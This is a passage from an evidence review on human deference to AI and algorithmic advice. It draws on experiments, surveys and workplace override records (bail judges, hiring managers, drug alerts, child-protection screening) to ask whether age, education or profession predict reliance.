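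Skill at the task mattered more. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who had got every round right.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a field experiment on freelance workers that does not test whether deference varies with education, though it may seem to. In July 2025, 450 workers in the United States, working through the online freelance marketplace Upwork, sorted blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". For each of 50 photographs, a worker chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if the two differed. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that a recruitment specialist would score their performance to help decide who would be invited back at double the pay.

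For some workers, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer:

| Result | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Both groups relied on the AI too little, since copying it every time would have made them about 85% accurate. Being observed made workers rely on it even less, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on their expected accuracy in the same task with the same AI.

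The workers' fear that relying on the AI would make them look bad was realistic. Almog later asked 93 of the returning workers to score other workers' results, and paid them more if they favoured people who went on to do well. They still took off about a third of a point for each percentage point of reliance on the AI, and added one point for each percentage point of accuracy.

Almog found no evidence that the effect of being observed varied with workers' education, previous jobs or earnings on the platform. Like the label effects among the Greek teachers, this result shows how much each group changed its behaviour, not how much it deferred. Graduates might still switch to the AI's answer far more often than non-graduates, both in private and when observed. The published comparisons by education can't show whether they do, because they cover only the effect of being observed.

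These results are also not strong evidence that the effect is the same for everyone. About two thirds of the workers had an undergraduate degree. Based on the precision of the overall estimate, a difference between them and the other workers would have to be about 8 points, nearly twice the average effect, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Almog's description of the response as "a population-wide pattern" is therefore stronger than the data support.

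The experiment suggests caution when comparing professions. A doctor whose hospital records every overruled suggestion may defer more or less than an anonymous participant in an online survey partly because the doctor is being monitored.

### Feedback and expertise in a subject

Whether people find out that advice was wrong can affect their deference far more than their education does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge with a language model. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers told the model which one to argue for.

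In one of their four experiments, 203 students each had five such conversations. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time ("helpful") or the wrong answer every time ("unhelpful"). About half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest did not. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, 95% on average. The model then argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. It persuaded students this often:

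| Feedback | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students became much more resistant to a model that had always been wrong only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The interaction between feedback and the model's record was highly significant.

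Every student in the 67% gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Feedback had shown them that the model was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In this experiment, though, feedback confirming that the model was right also seems to have increased trust, since students who received it were persuaded far more often than students who had the same helpful model without feedback.

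These results could help to explain differences between fields. A programmer often learns within minutes that suggested code doesn't work, while a historian may never find out that a chatbot misjudged someone's motives. This feedback, more than studying computer science, may make the programmer better at judging when to trust a chatbot. That is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was working in their own field.

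Jones and colleagues also found that, across their first three experiments, people who scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to engage in effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. The rate of persuasion fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this score. The effect is small, and it fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing ten traits (p = 0.054). The effect on how far people's confidence shifted remained significant.

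Participants who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability higher got more questions right at first and were more confident, but the model persuaded them about as often as it persuaded others. In probability, self-rated experts were slightly easier to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and most participants were psychology students, so the result is weak evidence about physicists or statisticians.

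Knowing the answer to the particular question did help people resist bad advice. A model arguing for the wrong answer would succeed an estimated 82% of the time with people who were right at first and 50% confident, and 60% of the time with those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence made less difference among people who were wrong at first. The doctors who knew the signs of fluid behind an eardrum were likewise better at resisting advice that contradicted what they knew. A general background in the subject seems to have helped these students little, at least at the level they had reached.

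In the fourth experiment, with online participants, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, and human participants did so 65% of the time. The difference is not a label effect, because the models and the humans made different arguments. The models' messages were about four times as long, and when the models argued for a true answer, they made far fewer false statements.

### Age

The nine-country experiment has the widest range of ages, from 18 to 93, and found almost no effect of age. Older people were slightly less likely to switch after AI advice. The effect was statistically significant but smaller than 0.05 percentage points per year of age, or 2.5 points over 50 years. Horowitz and Kahn detected no effect once they also adjusted for AI background and attitudes. But they modelled age as having a steady effect throughout life, so they could have missed a change that begins at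 75.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether age affects responses to right advice and to wrong advice. Participants judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as education and working hours. Of the participants, 219 had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Their age did not significantly predict how often their final answers matched the AI's, whether overall, when the AI was right, or when it was wrong.

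These estimates are imprecise. For two people 30 years apart, the older person's odds of matching a wrong suggestion could be anywhere from about 25% lower to 40% higher than the younger person's. The participants were 37 years old on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about people in their seventies.

Matching the AI is also an imperfect measure of deference, because people sometimes reach the same answer on their own. Suppose the AI is right in 100 cases. A younger person might get 80 of them right alone and accept the AI's correction in half of the other 20, while an older person might get 70 right alone and accept the correction in two thirds of the other 30. Both would match the AI 90 times, although the older person defers more.

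This is plausible, because older participants did slightly worse at the task. Someone 30 years older than another participant with the same practice score would be expected to get about one fewer of the 40 answers right. Behzad and colleagues include people who worked without the AI in this estimate, so it may partly reflect differences in skill.

None of these experiments specifically recruited older people, and several used tasks in which an effect of age would be hard to interpret. In the aircraft experiment, people had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden plane. Someone with poor eyesight would see less of it in that time and would have a good reason to accept advice from either an AI or a human. Horowitz and Kahn adjust for scores in the practice rounds, but those rounds had no time limit, so those scores would not fully show who had trouble seeing the plane quickly.

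Poorer memory could have a similar effect. People need to remember when an adviser was wrong to judge whether it is reliable. Someone who has forgotten its earlier mistakes will follow its next suggestion more readily, and a researcher may mistake this for trust in machines. Ageing could also reduce deference. People who struggle to read a recommendation on a crowded screen may ignore it, which would look like algorithm aversion.

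An experiment could separate these explanations by enlarging the images, removing the time limit and keeping a written record of the adviser's mistakes in view. If older people then deferred no more than younger people, eyesight, speed or memory would explain the original gap. If a gap remained, researchers could present the same advice as coming from a human to test whether the gap was specific to machines.

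Even then, age might not be the cause. People who were 70 in 2022 grew up without home computers, while people who were 25 grew up with the internet. A survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of being old from the effect of being born in the 1950s. If the cause is familiarity with computers, 70-year-olds in 2060 may behave differently.

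## Surveys of trust and reported use

Surveys find large differences in AI use between industries, education levels and ages, with young adults using it far more than older ones. Differences in stated trust are often smaller. No survey measures deference directly, and choosing to consult AI is different from following its advice. The age gap in use may therefore be compatible with experiments that found almost no effect of age on how often people follow automated advice.

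### What surveys ask

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether they "ever use" a chatbot and how often. The answers don't show what people do with the chatbot's replies.

Survey questions about trust can measure different things. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 54% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to. Someone could trust AI to be fair in this sense and still think it gets most facts wrong. Pew Research Center asked people who don't use chatbots whether distrust of the chatbots' accuracy was a reason, and 45% called it a major reason. Pew didn't ask users this question, so the two groups can't be compared.

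Other surveys ask whether people would let AI make a decision, such as whom to hire. Respondents see no advice and lose nothing by giving either answer. They may also act differently from how they answer, as did the Greek teachers who voiced doubts about AI grading but left its harsh marks unchanged.

Questions about checking come closest to measuring deference, but they rely on people noticing and remembering when they didn't check. Groups may also differ in what they count as checking. A salesperson might count a quick read of a chatbot's answer, while a chemist might not. Surveys also can't show whether the unchecked answers were right, so they can't distinguish automation bias from sensible reliance.

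### Trust and use by age and education

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), counts people as users if they use AI at least every few months, and as trusting AI if they are at least "somewhat willing" to trust it:

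| Group | Use AI | Trust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 84% | 51% |
| Aged 35–54 | 69% | 48% |
| Aged 55 or older | 44% | 38% |
| University education | 74% | 52% |
| No university education | 57% | 39% |
| AI training | 90% | 60% |
| No AI training | 49% | 37% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 40 points for use but only 13 for trust. The gap by education is 17 points for use and 13 for trust.

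These comparisons don't separate the effects of traits that often occur together. For example, 70% of people with high incomes had some AI training, compared with 18% of those with low incomes, and young people and graduates were also more likely to have had it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG fitted a model that predicts acceptance of AI from several traits at once, in which a larger weight means a stronger association. University education had a weight of at most 0.03, compared with 0.43 for trust in AI. Education may still influence acceptance through knowledge of AI and expected benefits, which the model accounts for separately.

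In the United States, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found a similar age gap in use. But the youngest of the 5,119 adults they surveyed were also the gloomiest about AI:

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively | Expect AI to affect society positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
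| 65 or older | 23% | 35% | 15% |

People can trust AI's answers and still be pessimistic about its effect on society. A young translator, for example, may fear for the future because chatbots translate well. This may partly explain why young people look more trusting in the global survey and more negative in the American one.

Averages for a whole age group can also mislead, because they mix users with non-users. About 30% of Americans under 30 were extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 or older. Among chatbot users, the figures were roughly 45% and 26%. The difference is still considerable, but the younger group's rate is less than twice the older group's, rather than five times as high.

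Trust and use can also move in opposite directions over time. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed twice, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3. The researchers suggest that experience of AI's errors lowered people's trust, but they surveyed different people each time, so they can't tell whether anyone's trust changed. New users may instead have been more sceptical than the early ones.

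### Who relies on answers without checking them?

In the same survey, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. The 66% consists of 24% who said they did so "rarely" and 42% who did so at least sometimes. The comparable figure among students who use AI was 76%, again including those who did so rarely.

The breakdown by age and training covers what the researchers call "complacent and inappropriate use", which includes not only relying on unchecked output but also uploading company data, breaking workplace rules and hiding the use of AI. Of employees under 35, 65% reported such behaviour, compared with 41% of those aged 55 or older. Age accounted for about 4% of the variation between employees, and AI training for about 3%.

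Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%). But they were also more likely to say that they regularly evaluate AI's output and consider its limitations (53% compared with 40%). An employee can do both by checking most answers and letting some through, so the results don't show whether training makes people more or less deferential.

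Questions about whether someone has ever done something also favour people who have had fewer chances to do it. Suppose two employees each skip the check on 5% of the answers they get. An occasional user who has had 10 answers has a 40% chance of having skipped at least one check, compared with 92% for a regular user who has had 50. A survey that asked whether they had ever skipped a check would probably make the regular user look more complacent, even though both skip checks at the same rate.

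The comparison between industries suggests that frequency of use matters. The share of employees using AI ranged from 43% to 85% across 18 sectors, with information technology, finance and media among the highest and government, healthcare and transport among the lowest. After accounting for how often people used AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use, but differences by age, training and income remained. They report no difference by university education. They say they report only differences that are statistically significant and meaningful, so any effect of education was probably small.

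Stated trust predicted less checking. In a model of how critically employees engage with AI's output, trust had a weight of −0.24 and AI literacy a weight of +0.41. This is the survey's best evidence that trust is related to something like deference. But the causation could run in either direction, because people who rarely check an AI's answers find fewer of its mistakes and have less reason to stop trusting it.

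Many search engines now show an AI-written summary above the links, and some people rely on it without checking further. In a survey of 2,208 American adults by Morning Consult (2025), 10% said they always read only the summary. Millennials, employed people and high earners were among the most likely to say so. YouGov found that younger, male and urban Americans tended to be more positive about such summaries, while older and rural Americans were more sceptical.

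People don't always choose to see AI summaries in search results. Pew Research Center found that 57% of American college graduates came across them often, compared with 38% of adults with less education, but graduates may search more. Among people who had seen the summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

### Does general trust predict willingness to defer?

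*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy about specific decisions. "Algority" is the paper's word for a tendency to treat algorithms as authorities where people might otherwise defer to human experts. Respondents said, for example, whether they would prefer a human or an AI to judge a criminal case, assess their credit or interview them for a job, and whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend who suggested another route.

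The researchers compared these answers with a score for general trust in automation. The table gives the correlations, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly:

| Question | Correlation with trust in automation |
|---|---|
| Replacing experts with AI | 0.26 |
| Expecting AI to make fewer errors in sensitive areas | 0.22 |
| AI judgment in a criminal case | 0.18 |
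| AI assessment of creditworthiness | 0.16 |
| Following a navigation system over a friend | 0.16 |
| Trusting an algorithm's prediction about a date | 0.15 |

These links are weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone with above-average trust has about a 58% chance of being above average in willingness to replace experts. With a correlation of 0.15, the chance is 55%, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Milella and Cabitza conclude that the differences are too small to matter much in practice.

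The researchers write in their abstract that the link appeared "particularly in high-stakes scenarios", but their results don't support this. The correlation is almost the same for a criminal judgment as for choosing a route. When they compared people with higher and lower trust, they also found no significant relationship between trust and belief in an algorithm's predictions about finding a job.

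People who attached more moral importance to authority were slightly less willing to let an AI judge a criminal case, with a correlation of −0.11. Respect for human authority may therefore not carry over to machines, but the relationship is weak and was not statistically significant in the other scenarios.

The survey provides little evidence about differences by background. The researchers first recruited computer science students and then reached others through the students' contacts, and more than 60% of the respondents were under 26. The researchers found only small differences between men and women, and they did not compare respondents by age, education or occupation.

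### Statistical literacy

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study led from the University of South Australia, tested whether people who understand statistics trust algorithms more. The 1,921 participants in 20 countries, mostly young adults, answered 14 questions about statistics and read 12 scenarios. Six were low-stakes, such as an app that recommends restaurants, and six were high-stakes, such as software that recommends whom to hire. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust each algorithm and recommend it to others.

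People who knew more statistics trusted algorithms more in low-stakes scenarios and less in high-stakes ones. When scenarios included a sentence about the algorithm's method and accuracy, people who got four more statistics questions right gave trust ratings that were, on average, about 0.18 points higher for low stakes and 0.17 points lower for high stakes. Each difference is about 0.15 standard deviations. Without that sentence, the low-stakes difference was 0.07 points.

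This result shows why a single question about "trust in AI" can hide a real difference. If science graduates know more statistics than humanities graduates, they might trust a restaurant app more and hiring software less, and a survey that averaged trust in the two would find no gap. The study didn't compare fields of study, so this is a prediction.

The researchers think people with more statistical knowledge better understand how algorithms can fail in important individual cases. Alternatively, the statistics questions may have partly measured general education, which the researchers recorded but left out of their main model. They also excluded 1,339 people with incomplete answers, who may have found the statistics harder than those who finished.

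Age had little effect. A person 40 years older would give ratings about 0.25 points lower, while ratings were 0.55 points higher for each additional point of familiarity with AI, data and algorithms, measured on a scale from 0 to 5.

The ratings also correlated at 0.69 with a separate questionnaire about willingness to trust. In the Italian survey, general trust was much more weakly linked to choices between AI and people. People's ratings of how much they would trust an algorithm may largely reflect a general attitude, while their choice between an algorithm and a friend also depends on what they think of the friend.

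### Students in different fields

Surveys of students often find more use of AI in engineering and the sciences than in the arts and humanities. *Disciplinary differences in undergraduate students' engagement with generative artificial intelligence* (Qu, Tan and Wang, 2024) cites a Swedish survey in which engineering students were the most positive about chatbots and students of humanities and medicine the least. But it also cites research that ranks biomedical and clinical sciences among the most engaged fields, so it is unclear where medicine ranks.

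In a survey of 193 undergraduates in Singapore, students in applied fields, whether technical like engineering or less technical like education, knew more about AI and were more inclined to use it than students in pure fields such as physics or history. Use for routine tasks, such as correcting grammar, was similar across fields, but use for more demanding tasks, such as generating ideas or writing advanced code, differed.

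The survey covered only 193 students across several types of field, so its estimates of the gaps are imprecise. Its measure of use had only three levels: no intention to use AI, an intention to use it, and current use. It therefore didn't distinguish occasional users from frequent ones.

In *Impact of ChatGPT in the Educational Field*, a master's thesis that reviews earlier research, Sadiq (2025) reports that science and engineering students often use ChatGPT for coding and problem-solving, while humanities students use it more for writing and language. Sadiq found few studies that compare the two groups directly.

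### Comparing gaps in use with gaps in behaviour

For age and education, the survey results can be set beside the nine-country aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn:

| Trait | Gap in use | Gap in stated trust | Gap in switching after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 points higher under 35 than at 55 or older | 13 points higher | Less than 2.5 points higher for someone 50 years younger |
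| Education | 17 points higher with university education | 13 points higher | 3.5 points higher at the top of a six-level scale than at the bottom |

The gaps in behaviour are much smaller than the gaps in use. The comparison is rough because the experiment took place in 2022 and used a single task, and switching is only one measure of deference. Everyone in the experiment also received advice, including people who would never have consulted an AI, so older people who choose to use chatbots could defer more or less than its older participants.

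Two groups can also report the same trust but behave differently, as the West Point cadets and the public did. Someone who saw only their survey answers would have expected them to be equally easy to mislead.

How often people use AI still affects how many of its mistakes they accept. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time. An engineer asks it 100 questions a month and accepts 40% of the wrong answers, while a historian asks 10 questions and accepts 80% of the wrong answers. The engineer accepts four wrong answers a month, and the historian accepts fewer than one. An employer trying to reduce errors might reasonably start with the engineer, even though the historian is more likely to accept any given wrong answer.

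## Records of decision aids in working use

Judges, recruiters, doctors and social workers receive automated advice at work, and records often show whether they followed it. These decisions have real consequences, unlike answers to a survey or a laboratory task. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, ranges from almost zero in some workplaces to more than nine tenths in others. It is a poor guide to which profession defers most, because it also depends on how good the system is, what counts as an override and what happens to people who make one.

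### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges decided whether to keep people charged with crimes in jail until trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for those who scored 6, about 16% of cases.

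The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. Defendants who could not pay the bail a judge set count as detained, so some of the 12% may reflect poverty more than disagreement with the algorithm.

The recommendations still seem to have influenced the judges. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from release to detention, though some of that drop could be due to the score itself, which rises from 5 to 6 at the same point. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides cleaner evidence from a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results are consistent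 with advice changing what a judge risks by making a decision. For example, a judge may worry less about releasing someone who then reoffends if an algorithm had recommended release, and could therefore follow the advice without believing it.

To find out whether overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A strict judge sees little misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) partly because so many defendants are in jail. The fair comparison for a judge who released 80% of defendants is therefore an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores. But the judge had detained some of those people, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Within each shift, however, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. This allowed the researchers to track how misconduct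 changed from stricter to more lenient judges and estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, so override rates alone could not have distinguished the two groups. Both groups overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper, but the better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

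The two groups also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The only notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This is a rare finding about previous profession, but it concerns skill rather than deference. It is also uncertain, because one group is only about six people (ten per cent of 62 judges) and the researchers warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how any one judge performed.

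### Hiring managers

Managers who hired against a test's advice also tended to get worse results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 companies that were filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire anyone they preferred. Once the test was in use, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

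For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every applicant with a better colour who went unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose six greens and four yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Four greens go unhired, so hiring the yellow counts as four exceptions. The maximum is 18, from hiring three yellows and no greens, so the exception rate is 4/18, or 22%.

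The average rate in the data was also 22%, but this doesn't mean that managers went against the test in 22% of their hires. In the example, they did so in one in three hires.

Half the workers in these jobs left within 99 days, a period that began with several weeks of paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. This might be because some managers happened to have weak green applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. These greens stayed roughly 14% longer, and yellows 12% longer, than the reds hired before them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, and that estimate is imprecise.

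The main weakness is that the data include hires but not job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager did not choose to make one. This is less likely in groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, and the results held when the researchers used only those groups. The researchers also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter service in return for faster work, since those who made more exceptions did not hire people who produced more per hour.

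### Clinicians and drug alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about problems such as a recorded allergy or an interaction between two drugs, and clinicians can usually dismiss the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of interaction warnings. The override rate averaged 79.8% and ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. In experiments, by contrast, doctors often accepted advice even when it was wrong.

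The override rate is high partly because many alerts are not useful. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 drug orders between August 2019 and June 2020. Researchers checked 382 of the alerts against medical records and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. A doctor who accepted every relevant alert and rejected every irrelevant one would have overridden 93% of those checked. But the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the system's other alerts were probably more useful.

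Override rates are lower in some systems that show fewer unimportant warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts, all from a screened list, shown between 2009 and 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60% of them. In a sample of 496 overrides, 68% were judged appropriate, but the sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, who may not be typical.

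The same staff can also override some types of alert far more often than others. In a set of intensive care units covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), staff overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function but only 2% of alerts about drugs for older patients. A general tendency to trust or distrust machines can't explain a gap that large within one group.

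Some overrides seem to be harmful. Across the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts considered between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. All five of the studies that examined injuries from drugs linked inappropriate overrides to more such injuries.

### Child-protection workers

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. The software selects "investigate" by default for high-risk reports and "do not investigate" for some low-risk ones. Supervisors can change the selection and regularly do, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's Department of Human Services. The department's earlier *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of the default decisions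 to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, tested whether child-protection hotline staff could tell when a risk-scoring tool was wrong. Staff were less likely to follow incorrect scores than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This suggests that they used some judgment and were not just reluctant to follow the tool. Few records of tools in working use separate correct advice from incorrect advice in this way.

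Workers can also benefit from a score without doing what it implies. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reported families in another US county. For some of the families, the teams deciding whom to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams did not have to use the tool, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. It set no default decision for them to override.

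Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the tool, although the teams investigated about as many families as before and no more of the children with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score helped them concentrate on what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

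In a similar trial in Northampton County, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) gave supervisors a risk score for some of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Staff in the two counties responded to their scores differently, but children seem to have benefited in both.

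A difference in information may explain the contrast between social workers and judges just as well as a difference in skill in using algorithms. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial knew what the caller had just alleged, while the score drew only on the family's past records. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained all the algorithm's inputs and a few further details. They had less to add, and many gave weight to details that did not predict misconduct.

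### Why override rates can't be ranked

The published rates count different things:

| Decision | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, advice to release | Defendants who stayed in jail | 12% |
| Bail, advice to detain | Defendants who got out | 54% |
| Hiring | Exceptions, as a share of the most possible | 22% |
| Prescribing | Interaction alerts that clinicians dismissed | 80% |
| Child protection, Allegheny | Automatic decisions to investigate that staff reversed | 39% |

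The rates for clinicians and judges in this table measure different things. Clinicians appear far more defiant because a drug alert appears only when the software objects to an order, whereas the judges' overall rate of 18% includes all the cases in which they and the algorithm agreed. In the hospital system with 39,286 alerts, about one order in ten triggered an alert. If doctors there dismissed 80% of the alerts, they went against the software in about 8% of all orders, and by that measure they would appear more deferential than the judges.

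Even rates that count the same thing depend on how accurate each system is:

override rate = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice rejected) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

Suppose loan officers and building inspectors both reject 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. The loan officers' system is right 95% of the time and the inspectors' system 70%:

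- Loan officers: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 8.75%
- Building inspectors: 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 80% = 27.5%

Both groups defer equally, but the inspectors override their system three times as often because the systems differ. If the groups swapped systems, their override rates would swap too. Equal rates can be just as misleading, because inspectors who rejected 27.5% of recommendations at random would match these inspectors' override rate but catch only 27.5% of the mistakes instead of 80%.

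Accountability also changes how the same people respond to the same system. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The effect soon faded, and defendants' misconduct changed little. By contrast, the online workers in Almog's experiment followed AI advice less when an evaluator could see them do it. This may be because releasing a dangerous defendant can lose a judge an election, while copying an AI can make an online worker look unsure of their own judgment.

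Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk tool to help decide whom to detain. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that they almost never overrode it in favour of release, and suggests that they may lack independence. The bail judges, by contrast, released more than half of the people their algorithm would have detained. This difference is only weak evidence that immigration officers trust algorithms more than judges do, because an officer who distrusts the tool may still follow it to avoid trouble with a supervisor.

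The effort it takes to override advice matters too. *Risk Assessment as Policy* also cites evidence that New York police officers made fewer street stops once each stop required more paperwork. A similar requirement could discourage people from overriding an algorithm they think is wrong. Prescribers can often dismiss an alert with a brief reason, and "will monitor" is among the most common.

Workload may have a similar effect. In records that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode 94% of interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency staff have less time to read warnings, but they also treat different patients with different drugs, so workload may explain only part of the gap.

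### Logs of chatbot conversations

Court and hospital systems record a final decision but not what the person would have decided without advice. Chatbot logs don't record that either, and often lack the final decision too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) has the final decisions because it combines students' conversations with their quiz answers. In autumn 2023, 182 students at Johns Hopkins University had 315 conversations with ChatGPT-4 during quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The researchers used another language model to label whether the chatbot was right, whether it addressed the question and whether the student followed it. Its labels matched human ones more than 85% of the time.

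Students followed the chatbot in about 52% of conversations. The published counts give these rates for each kind of answer:

| Chatbot's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 | 62% |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 | 4% |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 | 54% |

The students nearly always noticed when an answer missed their question, but there is little evidence that they could tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between 62% and 54% is only about 1.1 standard errors, even treating every conversation as independent.

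When the chatbot gave wrong advice, the students followed it and got the question wrong 23% of the time. When it gave right, relevant advice, they ignored it and got the question wrong 22% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI, pointing out that the first mistake happened only 13 times and the second 46 times. But the chatbot gave nearly four times as many right, relevant answers as wrong ones, so the lower count of over-reliance reflects the chatbot's accuracy more than the students' caution.

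It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether someone followed advice. Half of the students who followed correct advice still got the question wrong, perhaps often because they misapplied it. In one published example, a student received the correct formula relating heat to entropy and then put in the wrong numbers. Zheng and colleagues classify this as following the advice, but they write in their explanation of the example that the student did not follow it.

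The study pools all five subjects, so it doesn't show whether physics students defer more than economics students. Chatbot companies have far larger logs and could count how often users question an answer or ask for a source. Comparing these counts between fields would still be risky, because people also check answers in ways that chat logs don't record. A programmer may run the suggested code in another window, while a lawyer may ask the chatbot for the case it relied on. The lawyer would then look more careful in the log, even if both had checked equally well.

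Logs can also lead researchers to confuse a user's field with the field of the question. If a company infers occupation from what people ask about, a historian who wants help with a spreadsheet formula may be counted as an analyst. If such historians accept more advice on this unfamiliar subject than analysts do, the data would overstate analysts' deference.

An employer could avoid most of these problems by borrowing from the judge-advisor experiments. For a random sample of cases, staff would enter their own answer before seeing the system's, and someone would later check which was right. The records would show how often each group gave up a right answer or rejected a useful correction. To compare professions fairly, the employer would still have to give them the same system and cases.

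## Pooled studies and the size of group differences

Most of the evidence so far comes from single experiments, surveys or workplaces, often with too few people in each group to show whether the groups differ. Meta-analyses combine many studies to get more precise estimates. In those that cover AI, age and education have little or no detectable relationship with trust in AI, while the system's ability and the kind of task matter more. None of them estimates the effect of field of study.

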